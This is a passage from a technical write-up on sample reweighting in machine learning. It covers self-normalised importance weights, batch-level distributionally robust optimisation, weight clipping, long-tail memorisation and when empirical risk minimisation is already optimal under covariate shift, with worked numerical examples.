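Dividing by the sum of the batch's weights makes the estimated loss a ratio of two random quantities, Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ. Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. According to *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2018), it can reduce variance but makes the estimate biased, and whether it helps overall depends on the task. The bias arises because the average of 1/x is larger than 1 divided by the average of x. *Amortized Population Gibbs Samplers with Neural Sufficient Statistics* (2019) relates the size of the bias to the variance of the weights. According to *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024), the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

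For up-weighted rare samples, the bias pulls training back towards ERM. Suppose one sample in eight is rare, with a raw weight of 5, and batches are random. The share of the total weight that rare samples receive on average then depends on the batch size:

| Batch size | Share of weight on rare samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 27.6% |
| 32 | 39.6% |
| Whole dataset | 41.7% |

At a batch size of 32, normalising removes little of the extra weight, but rarer samples or larger weights would need larger batches. Batches also need to be random, because a data loader that groups similar samples, for example by source or length, may produce some batches made up entirely of rare samples. Normalising then turns their raw weights of 5, 5, 5, 5 into 1, 1, 1, 1, which removes the extra weight.

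A normalised weight measures a sample only relative to the others it was normalised with. Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, train an image generator on several classes and several strengths of weighting at once. They show that normalising over the mixed batch changes how much each combination of class and strength counts, so they normalise within each combination. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) normalises within each class and then gives all classes equal total weight, which prevents class imbalance from dominating the result. It uses the weights for resampling, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the weights in the batch.

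*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) shows how changing which samples are weighted against each other can reverse a method's purpose. The method trains a model on images altered to mislead it. The exact version weights several altered copies of the same image against each other. To save compute, the practical version uses one altered copy per image and normalises over the batch, so different images are weighted against each other. With the original steep weight function, the weights of the hardest images would fall almost to zero and the easiest images would dominate. The practical version uses a gentler exponent to prevent this.

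Other kinds of normalisation can suppress low-scoring samples more than dividing by the mean does. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025), which scores samples by their usefulness for a held-out set, rescales each batch's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In batch A, this rule would give weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1, removing the ordinary samples from the update. In batch B, it would require dividing zero by zero.

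Weighting samples only within a batch cannot make up for how rarely some classes appear across batches. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) computes suitable weights for the classes present in each batch. But common classes appear in almost every batch and rare ones in few, so the rare classes still have a weak total influence on training. The method adds a second set of weights to correct for this.

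### How large is the bias in batch-level DRO?

DRO chooses its weights to make the weighted loss as large as possible, within limits. The exact version does this over the whole training distribution, while a batch version does it separately for each batch and averages the results. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the batch objective is on average no larger than the exact one, and they bound the gap for three forms of DRO. The table gives these bounds without constant factors, for batch size n and losses between 0 and M.

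| Form of DRO | Shortfall is at most of order |
|---|---|
| Average loss on the worst fraction α of the data (conditional value at risk, CVaR) | M/√(αn) |
| Worst distribution within a χ² distance ρ of the training data | M · √((1 + ρ)/n), up to a logarithmic factor |
| Worst distribution, minus a penalty of λ times the χ² distance | M²/(λn) |

The χ² distance grows with the variance of the weights.

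To see where the shortfall comes from, suppose 10% of samples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The average loss on the worst 10% is then 1. In a batch of 10, the worst 10% is a single sample, and only 65% of batches contain a sample with a loss of 1, so the batch objective averages 0.65. A batch with three such samples can't compensate for a batch with none, because its objective is still 1. With batches of 100, the average rises to 0.88. Ten times as many samples therefore cut the shortfall by a factor of about three, which is consistent with the √n in the first bound.

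In experiments, Levy and colleagues found that the bias was small for most batch sizes above 10, but the bounds on it vary with the setting. For CVaR, the bound depends on αn, the expected number of samples in a batch of n that come from the worst fraction α, so a batch of 100 is large for the worst 10% but small for the worst 0.1%.

### Memory across batches

One remedy for small batches is to carry information from one batch to the next. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) do this for predefined groups in *STaR-DRO*. They train language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups are nine types of communication, and each batch has three examples per device, so most groups are absent from any given batch.

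For each group g in the batch, they update a running average of the loss,

L_g ← (1 − ρ) · L_g + ρ · L̂_g

where L̂_g is the group's loss in the current batch and ρ is a smoothing rate that falls from 0.3 to 0.03 during training. (This ρ is unrelated to the χ² distance above.) Absent groups keep their old value. The method compares these averages to find groups that remain hard, and converts the result into multipliers between 1 and a ceiling of 10 to 30. No group's multiplier falls below 1. The final loss is still a weighted mean over the batch.

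Fodeh and colleagues removed the components one at a time on a model with 3 billion parameters. F1 is measured over the nine types and given relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Version | Change in F1 (points) | Average group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0.328 |
| Standard group DRO | −2.11 | 0.301 |
| Full method | +1.13 | 0.293 |
| Without smoothing | +0.07 | 0.310 |
| Without bounded multipliers | −0.55 | 0.310 |

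Smoothing accounts for almost all of the gain in F1, but the gain is only about one point on a single model. Standard group DRO has a much lower F1 than the version without smoothing but also a lower average group loss, so the methods rank differently on the two measures.

Smoothing makes the estimate of a group's difficulty less noisy, but it doesn't remove the effect of dividing by the batch's weights. Three samples with the same multiplier still have equal weights after the division, whether the multiplier is 1 or 30. Smoothing also relies on seeing many samples from each group. An individual sample usually appears only once per epoch, so a running average for that sample would update slowly.

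A running average of the normaliser would address the problem of dividing each batch by its own mean weight. In the example above, dividing both batches by a long-run mean weight of 1.5 preserves the ratio of 5. As Kumar and colleagues note, some earlier DRO methods keep a moving average of the weights for a similar purpose, which adds another setting to tune. If the scores are fixed before training, normalising once over the whole dataset, as *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* does, and keeping the weights fixed afterwards solves the problem exactly.

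### Density errors and clipping

Inverse-density weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated log-density because they exponentiate them. An error of ε multiplies the weight 1/p̂^τ by exp(−τε), so an estimate that is 5 too low multiplies the weight by 148 at τ = 1 and by 12 at τ = 0.5. Falkiewicz and colleagues derive the same relation for their weights, which are powers of a ratio of two densities, and warn that moderate errors can let a few samples dominate training.

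Errors in log p̂ reduce the effective sample size even if they average to zero. Suppose all samples have the same true density, but the errors follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In a large dataset, the effective sample size is then a fraction exp(−τ²σ²) of the actual size. For τ = 1, this is 37% at σ = 1 and 2% at σ = 2. Halving τ to 0.5 raises the σ = 2 figure to 37%.

In high dimensions, even a perfectly accurate density estimate gives extreme weights. For a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions, a typical size for an embedding, the log-density has a standard deviation of 16 across samples. A sample one standard deviation below the mean log-density would have about 9 million times the weight of a sample at the mean. *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2021) simulated self-normalised weights and found that, from 100 dimensions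 upwards, the two largest weights made up almost all of the total, however many samples there were.

Clipping limits the influence of such weights. With a cap of 3, batch A's raw weights become 1, 1, 1 and 3, and its effective sample size rises from 2.3 to 3. A smaller exponent also reduces the concentration, but it shrinks every difference between samples. Falkiewicz and colleagues use both methods on ImageNet, because an exponent small enough to control the extreme weights would have flattened meaningful differences among the rest. They describe clipping as accepting bias in exchange for stability, since the clipped weights no longer correspond to the original target.

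Loukas and colleagues make this trade explicit. Their upper bound on a model's loss under the uniform distribution includes the term

2β · √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

where β is the largest possible weight, n is the number of training samples and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.24 at β = 5 and 4.9 at β = 100. The losses in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless in the second case. Lowering β shrinks this term but increases another, the distance between the uniform distribution and the reweighted training distribution.

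On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues' exponential weights worked best with the loss clipped at 1. Removing the clipping lowered accuracy by about 1%, at least as much as the method's gain over ERM. As they raised the clipping level, accuracy fell towards the unclipped result. They clip the loss only inside the weight function, so a very hard sample still contributes a gradient. Clipping the training loss itself would set that gradient to zero.

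A cap also limits the emphasis on rare samples that are correctly labelled and relevant to the target.

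## Why might emphasising rare samples help when the data shift?

Extra weight on rare samples makes training noisier, so it is only worthwhile if it improves results on the test data. That depends on how the test data may differ from the training data. Some arguments for the extra weight are based on the goal of performing well on the worst test distribution within a stated set, while another is based on how models learn uncommon kinds of sample.

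### Preparing for any diverse test distribution

Loukas and colleagues assume that the test distribution is unknown but lies within a known domain X and covers a good part of it. They measure coverage by entropy. The uniform distribution u has the highest entropy possible on X, and the test distribution q may fall short of it by at most γ, the entropy gap. The distributionally diverse (DD) risk of a classifier f is its expected loss under the worst such distribution:

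r_dd(f; γ) = max E_q[ℓ(f(x), f\*(x))], over all q on X with H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ

Here f\* is the function that gives the correct labels. A distribution that is uniform on a fraction e^(−γ) of the domain has an entropy gap of γ. When γ = 0, the only allowed test distribution is the uniform one. When γ = 0.5, the test data may also be spread evenly over any 61% of the domain. As γ grows without limit, the DD risk approaches the loss at the worst input.

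Their Theorem 3.1 states that training on the uniform distribution gives the best guarantee against DD risk. It uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, and assumes that training can reach the same expected error ε, below 1/2, on any training distribution. It then compares the worst classifiers that have this error. The proof looks at the volume of the region E where the classifier is wrong:

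1. Among all distributions that put a given probability on E, the one with the highest entropy is flat inside E and flat outside it.
2. The DD risk is therefore the largest probability that such a two-level distribution can put on E before its entropy falls below the limit. A larger E allows a higher probability, so the DD risk grows with the volume of E.
3. If the training distribution is uniform, an error of ε means that E fills exactly a fraction ε of the domain. If it isn't uniform, some region with probability ε fills a larger fraction. A classifier that is wrong exactly there has the same training error but a higher DD risk.

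For example, suppose one half of the domain holds 90% of the training data and the other half holds 10%. A classifier with 5% error could make all its mistakes in the sparse half, where 5% of the data covers a quarter of the domain. In that case, its DD risk at γ = 0.5 is 73%, compared with 38% for a classifier with 5% error on uniform data.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the DD risk using r_u, the classifier's error on the uniform distribution. In simplified form, the bound is

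r_dd(f; γ) ≤ min{ (γ + log 2) / (−log r_u), r_u + √(γ/2) }

For r_u = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the first expression is 1.193/4.605 ≈ 0.26 and the second is 0.51, so the DD risk is at most 0.26. The two-level distribution in the proof gives the exact value, which is about 0.22.

An error of 1% on uniform data can therefore become 22% on test data that are still fairly diverse. Improvement is also slow because the first expression depends on the logarithm of r_u. Halving the bound of 0.26 requires an error of 0.01% instead of 1%. Once r_u reaches e^(−γ), the DD risk is 1. If the inputs have ten independent coordinates and the test data stay within half the range of each, γ is 10 · log 2 ≈ 6.9, and r_u must be below 0.1% to guarantee anything. Loukas and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality, which is avoided only if the test distribution is diverse enough.

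They also note that Theorem 3.1 doesn't account for inductive bias (the tendency of a model, data representation or optimiser to favour some functions over others) or for the gap between the error on a finite training set and the expected error. They add that the theorem is less relevant when something is known about the test distribution, for instance from unlabelled test samples.

The assumption of equal error also matters a lot for weighting. Collecting uniform data adds samples in the sparse half of the domain, while weighting only makes the existing ones count for more. The weighted model may therefore have a higher error on the uniform distribution than a model trained on uniform data. Loukas and colleagues address this trade-off in a separate theorem. Their setting also assumes that labels are a fixed function of the input, so it covers the night fox from the earlier example but not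 the ambiguous blur or the mislabelled dog.

### Preparing for the worst reweighting of the training data

The entropy gap H(u) − H(q) between the uniform distribution u and a test distribution q equals the KL divergence KL(q‖u). DD risk is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in which the allowed test distributions lie near the uniform distribution instead of the training distribution. Standard DRO needs no density estimate, because the losses determine the weights.

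With a KL penalty, the weights are the probabilities qᵢ that maximise

Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ − λ · Σᵢ qᵢ log(n qᵢ)

The second sum is the KL divergence from equal weights of 1/n, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the derivative with respect to qᵢ has the same value for every sample at the maximum. This means that ℓᵢ − λ log(n qᵢ) is constant, which gives

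qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ)

Substituting these weights back turns the objective into λ · log[(1/n) · Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)]. Its gradient is Σᵢ qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, the same as if the weights were constant. With losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the last sample receives 33% of the total weight at λ = 5 and 69% at λ = 1. As λ grows, the weights approach the equal weights of ERM.

CVaR, the average loss on the worst fraction α of samples, replaces the penalty with a cap on each weight. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* defines it as the largest weighted average loss possible when the weights sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn). To reach that maximum, each of the αn samples with the highest losses gets weight 1/(αn) and the rest get zero, so each update trains only on those high-loss samples. In the example with four losses, α = 0.25 gives all the weight to the last sample.

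CVaR is attractive because it needs no group labels. If a subpopulation makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, giving its samples equal weight and the rest none satisfies the cap, so its average loss can't exceed the CVaR. A low CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore means that every group with at least 10% of the data has a low average loss, including groups nobody has thought of.

The size of the allowed set also determines what DRO protects against. Kumar and colleagues rely on earlier results for sets that shrink in proportion to 1/n. For these sets, the robust loss is approximately the average loss plus a multiple of √(variance of the losses / n), and it bounds the expected loss on the training distribution. Such a small set corrects for the finite sample, so improvements from it are not evidence of robustness to shift. Protection against a real shift requires a set that stays large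 as n grows.

Because the weights depend only on the losses, the argument supports emphasising rare samples only to the extent that the model predicts them badly.

### Can the robust objective return the ERM classifier?

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) raises a serious objection to DRO for classification. It proves that, under the zero-one loss, the robust loss rises and falls with the ordinary error rate, so the same classifiers minimise both as long as the robust loss can be kept below 1. The result holds for uncertainty sets defined by any f-divergence, including KL and χ².

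Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a short proof for CVaR. Each sample has a loss of 0 or 1, so the worst fraction α contains the mistakes first. If the error rate R is below α, mistakes make up R/α of that fraction, and otherwise they fill it. Hence

CVaR = min{1, R/α}

which depends only on how many mistakes there are. Consider a rare group with 5% of the data. Classifier A is wrong on 4% of all samples, all of them in the rare group, so its accuracy there is 20%. Classifier B is wrong on 5% of samples, spread evenly, so its accuracy on the rare group is 95%. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, and the robust objective prefers A.

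This is consistent with the guarantee for subpopulations, which only covers groups with a share of at least α. The problem arises because the set of allowed distributions includes reweightings that no real shift would produce. For any classifier, the worst reweighting concentrates weight on the examples it misclassifies.

The argument of Loukas and colleagues relies on the same property. DD risk also depends only on the error rate under the distribution at the centre of the set. Here that distribution is uniform, so the right strategy is to reduce the error on uniform data. When the training distribution is at the centre, the right strategy is to reduce the ordinary training error, as ERM does.

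In practice, training minimises a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, rather than the zero-one loss. Hu and colleagues also show that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO with common losses has a solution that predicts the most probable label under the training distribution, as ERM does. With finite data and any differentiable model with a single output, they show that each stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily.

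In binary classification, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct prediction. With KL weights at λ = 1, exp(ℓ) is 1 + e^(−m), so minimising the robust objective is equivalent to minimising the unweighted average of e^(−m), known as the exponential loss. This steeper loss can change the classifier if the model can't fit every sample, but the change comes from greater sensitivity to large errors, including outliers, and isn't directed at any particular shift.

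Hu and colleagues propose restricting the set of allowed distributions. Users divide the data into groups according to the shifts they expect, and all samples in a group share one weight, so the allowed distributions differ only in the groups' proportions. The robust loss then no longer follows the ordinary error rate. They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. The table shows the test errors, in per cent, for four of them. The worst case allows the class proportions to move by a KL divergence of 0.5.

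| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | DRO over samples | DRO over classes | Worst-case error: ERM | DRO over samples | DRO over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |

DRO over individual samples had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets, and a lower worst-case error on only two. DRO over classes lowered the worst-case error on seven, but usually raised the ordinary error. The comparison favours DRO over classes, since the test shift is exactly the one it trains for. Still, it shows that DRO can lower a classifier's worst-case error when someone supplies the right groups.

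Zhai and colleagues keep the unrestricted set and randomise the classifier instead. For example, five classifiers might each be 90% accurate, with no two wrong on the same sample. Choosing one at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but spreads the errors over more samples, so no sample has an expected error above 0.2. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.2, compared with 1 for any of the five alone.

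The objection applies to weights chosen as the worst case for the current classifier. Weights from a density model are fixed before training and correspond to one specific target distribution, so they can favour classifier B over A. The objection also largely doesn't apply to regression, because training and testing usually use the same loss, though Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can still have a strong influence.

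### Learning from the long tail

The long-tail argument is about the information in rare samples, not a worst case. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of rare ones makes up much of the rest. An algorithm can't predict the label well for many of these rare subpopulations until it has seen a sample from them.

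A training set of n samples then contains many singletons, the only representatives of their subpopulations. Some come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which matter for test accuracy. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they are effectively outliers. One sample isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the only way to get the useful singletons right is to fit the useless ones too. In the simplest version of the model, which has no label errors, Feldman proves that

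expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons not fitted)

with τ₁ = E[a²(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹]

where a is the frequency of a subpopulation. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this case τ₁ is about 0.47/n and singletons make up about 17% of the samples. With ten classes, an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error about 7 points above the optimum.

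Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in image classifiers. They scored how strongly a training sample is memorised by how much more often models predict its label correctly when trained with the sample than without it. To estimate this, they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the training data and compared the networks trained on a given image with the rest. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6.

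They found clearer evidence in individual pairs of images. On CIFAR-100, they identified 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. Most of these test images depended on a single training image. The strongest effects mostly involved near-duplicates, which resulted from how the dataset was collected, but more than 80% of the influence scores were below that range.

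These results are good evidence for keeping atypical samples, but they don't show whether to give them extra weight. The benefit comes from fitting the samples' labels, and ERM already fits most singletons with a weight of 1, since standard training typically reaches 95–100% training accuracy, according to Feldman and Zhang. Extra weight could help more when, for example, strong regularisation or a small model prevents these samples from being fitted. Feldman and Zhang expect limits on memorisation to do the most harm to under-represented subpopulations.

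The theory also assumes that the test data come from the training distribution. In the Zipf example, each singleton makes up 1/n of the training set, but its subpopulation has an expected frequency of only 0.47/n. The ratio of target to training share is therefore below 1 on average, which gives no reason to raise the weight of singletons unless a shift makes the tail more common. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare samples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

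Extra weight would also go to samples that aren't worth learning. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that models memorise useless or mislabelled tail samples as strongly as those that improve predictions on test data. Fitting a wrong label may do little damage if the sample is the only one from its subpopulation. Feldman notes that fitting a wrong label can be harmful in a well-represented subpopulation, where the other samples already show the correct label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

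The choice of embeddings can also affect which samples a density score identifies as rare. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets, using the network's embeddings as inputs. Only 38 images appeared memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the full network. The first network had already moved the embeddings of memorised images close to those of other images in their class, so a density score computed from these embeddings could miss the samples that the long-tail argument is about.

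### Optimising the training distribution directly

Both the uniform distribution and the worst-case reweightings are substitutes for knowing the test data. In *Learning Where to Learn*, Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025) assume partial knowledge, in the form of a set of possible test distributions and the probability of each. They look for the training distribution that gives the lowest average error over this set. Their work covers regression, including electrical impedance tomography, which infers the conductivity inside an object from voltages and currents on its boundary. Researchers can choose which voltage patterns to apply when they generate training data for this task.

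For a model G, a true function G\*, a training distribution ν and a test distribution ν′, they prove that

error on ν′ ≤ error on ν + (L + L\*) · W₁(ν, ν′)

The constants L and L\* limit how quickly G and G\* can change. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Spreading out the training data lowers the bound only if it brings the data closer to the possible test distributions without raising the training error too much. Samples from regions that no test distribution reaches can raise the bound. The uniform recommendation, by contrast, assumes that the test data could be anywhere in the domain.

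One of their two methods solves a nested problem. The inner step fits a model to the current training distribution, and the outer step adjusts that distribution to reduce the average test error. They derive the gradients for kernel methods, which are models linear in a fixed set of features, and leave extending the method to neural networks for future work. The other method minimises an upper bound similar to the one above, which takes less computation. In their experiments, both methods gave lower out-of-distribution errors than ERM with a fixed training distribution.

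With unlimited data and a free choice of ν, training on the mixture of the test distributions solves the nested problem, because the average error over those distributions equals the error on their mixture. Optimising ν can improve on this when samples are limited or when ν must have a simpler form than the mixture, such as a single Gaussian.

Both methods also need the correct output for any input they select. In impedance tomography, a simulation can supply it, but a fixed set of labelled photographs has labels only for the photographs it contains.

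## When does the extra weight cost accuracy on ordinary data?

Extra weight on rare samples can lower in-distribution (ID) accuracy in two ways. A model with limited capacity may be unable to fit the rare samples without fitting the common ones less well. Unequal weights also make the model depend more on a few samples, so it would change more if it were trained on a new dataset of the same size (higher variance). More data reduces the variance but doesn't help with limited capacity.

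### Limited capacity

Consider a model that can output only one constant, c, whatever the input. The correct value is 0 for 90% of samples and 1 for the other 10%, and the loss is the squared error. If each rare sample has weight r and each common one has weight 1, training gives the weighted mean:

c = 0.1r / (0.9 + 0.1r)

| Weight r | Output c | Loss on common samples | Loss on rare samples | Average loss on ordinary data |
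|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A ninefold weight gives the two groups equal total weight and equalises their losses, but it nearly triples the average loss. Smaller weights raise the average loss much less, because it equals 0.09 + (c − 0.1)², which is flat near the ERM solution. Doubling the weight lowers the rare group's loss by 0.14 and raises the average by only 0.007.

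Accuracy changes more abruptly. If the model predicts "1" whenever c is above 0.5, its in-distribution accuracy is 90% at weights below 9 and drops to 10% at weights above 9.

If the model can identify a sample's group from the input, it can output 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Both losses are then zero for any positive weights, and the trade-off disappears. The trade-off also disappears with noisy labels if the weights depend only on the input. Such weights don't change p(y | x), so with unlimited data a sufficiently flexible model learns the same predictions with or without them.

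### Variance and partial weights

Suppose the values are noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and both groups have the same true mean, so a single constant is now the correct model. With 100 samples, 10 of them rare, the plain average has a variance of 1/100. Giving the rare samples nine times the weight reduces the effective sample size to 36 and raises the variance to 1/36. Both averages estimate the same mean, so the weighting only adds noise.

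Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the choice of weights for maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that give the observed labels the highest probability. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y | x), and misspecified otherwise. Shimodaira shows that for very large samples, the best weights are the density ratios q/p if the model is misspecified and equal weights if it is well specified. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two.

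Kimura and Hino give Shimodaira's compromise as (q/p)^τ, with τ between 0 and 1. If the target q is uniform, this weight equals the inverse-density weight 1/p^τ, up to a constant factor.

The constant model shows all three cases. Suppose the groups' true means are either equal or 0.3 apart, and the target contains equal numbers from both groups. A rare sample then has 9 times the weight of a common one at τ = 1 and 3 times at τ = 0.5. The table shows how much the expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible constant for the same test data.

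| True means | Training samples | Test data | τ = 0 (ERM) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | Balanced or ordinary | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 apart | 100 | Balanced | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 apart | 100 | Ordinary | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 apart | 1,000 | Balanced | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 apart | 1,000 | Ordinary | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.017 |

When the means differ, ERM has the lowest error on ordinary data throughout. With 100 samples, full weights give an error 0.032 higher than ERM's, with 0.018 from variance and 0.014 from moving the constant towards the rare group. With 1,000 samples, variance adds only 0.002, but moving the constant still adds 0.014. On balanced data, the partial exponent does best with 100 samples, and full weights do best with 1,000.

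Shimodaira chooses the weights with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss on the target. Kimura and Hino also describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the losses on held-out samples by q/p. This gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the target loss, but large weights make it noisy too. For a uniform target u, Loukas and colleagues apply an earlier result that guarantees a reliable estimate only when the number of held-out samples is well above e^KL(u‖p). If the divergence is 10, the guarantee requires well over 22,000 samples.

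Kimura and Hino's survey describes another compromise, the relative weight q/[(1 − a)p + aq], which never exceeds 1/a. Like the partial exponent, it increases stability but introduces some bias and adds a setting to tune.

### The second moment of the weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure the cost of variance for importance weights that are known exactly. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

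target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M · ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 · E[w²] · ln(1/δ)/n)

where M is the largest possible weight and E[w²] is the weights' second moment, their mean square over the training distribution. The mean weight is 1, so the second moment is 1 plus the variance of the weights. In a large sample, n/E[w²] is approximately the effective sample size.

For the balanced target above, the importance weights are 0.56 and 5, and their second moment is 2.8. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.14, compared with 0.08 if all weights are 1. When the model is chosen from a finite set, the logarithm of the set's size is added to ln(1/δ). The weights multiply this sum, so they increase the two terms by more when the set is larger.

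The term with M, the largest weight, shrinks like 1/n, while the second-moment term shrinks only like 1/√n, so the second moment matters more in large samples. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on the second moment isn't just an artefact of how the upper bound was proved. Under mild conditions, with at least a fixed positive probability, the gap between weighted training loss and target loss is at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)) for some model in the set.

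The second moment is also a more sensible measure of how different two distributions are. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05, which are almost identical even though the ratio of their densities has no upper limit. The second moment is only 1.0025, because the huge weights occur where both distributions have almost no samples. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a separate bound that requires only a finite second moment but shrinks more slowly, at roughly n^(−3/8).

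A target distribution much wider than the training data poses a greater risk to accuracy. Cortes and colleagues consider training data with a standard deviation of 1 and a target with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. In a training set of 10,000, the most extreme sample typically lies about 4.3 from the mean and has about 9,000 times the weight of a sample at the centre. A few such samples largely determine which model training selects.

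For Gaussians, the second moment of the importance weights is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times that of the target. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit in a two-dimensional classification problem. At a ratio of 0.75, the error with importance weighting fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. At 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training samples.

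Cortes and colleagues tested capping in the easier version of this problem, where the weights are known exactly. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then performance got worse. Sorting the weights into quantiles and replacing each weight with its quantile's average worked better, and the model learned faster than with the original weights. Loukas and colleagues, by contrast, found that capping roughly the top 1% was a robust choice, probably because they had to estimate their weights. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to help more when large weights come from estimation errors than when they are correct.

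### When ERM is already optimal

Shimodaira's result for well-specified models compared ERM only with other weighted estimators, and only for very large samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to finite samples and to all algorithms that learn from labelled training data without target labels. Up to a constant factor, no such algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee on the target than unweighted maximum likelihood.

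In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) argues that ERM has the right objective here. The true parameters minimise the expected value of −log p_θ(y | x) at every input x, so they also minimise its average over any distribution of inputs, including the training and target distributions. Weights can't improve this objective, so they only affect how precisely the training data determine the parameters.

Ge and colleagues show that the target loss of maximum likelihood exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount of order

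Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n

up to a logarithmic factor. I_S is the Fisher information of the training data, which measures how precisely they determine each parameter. I_T is the same matrix for the target and measures how much errors in the parameters matter there. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters.

If a model has one parameter, y = θx + noise, and its inputs have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training and 2 in the target, the trace is 4. The excess loss of ERM is then four times as high as without a shift, but it still falls like 1/n. If both input distributions are Gaussian, weighting makes θ much harder to estimate, because the ideal weights have an infinite second moment and the usual formula for the variance of the weighted estimate diverges.

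It is less clear how far this result applies to neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models can represent almost any relation and are therefore approximately well specified. But their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single local minimum and that the sample size exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. Large networks don't fit these assumptions well. Ge and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ERM is suboptimal for kernel models, which have no fixed number of parameters.

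When the model is misspecified, ERM is provably no longer the best choice, and importance weighting is provably optimal in certain worst cases if the density ratio is bounded. The case for weights therefore depends on the misspecification affecting performance on the target distribution.

### The trade-off in Theorem 4.2

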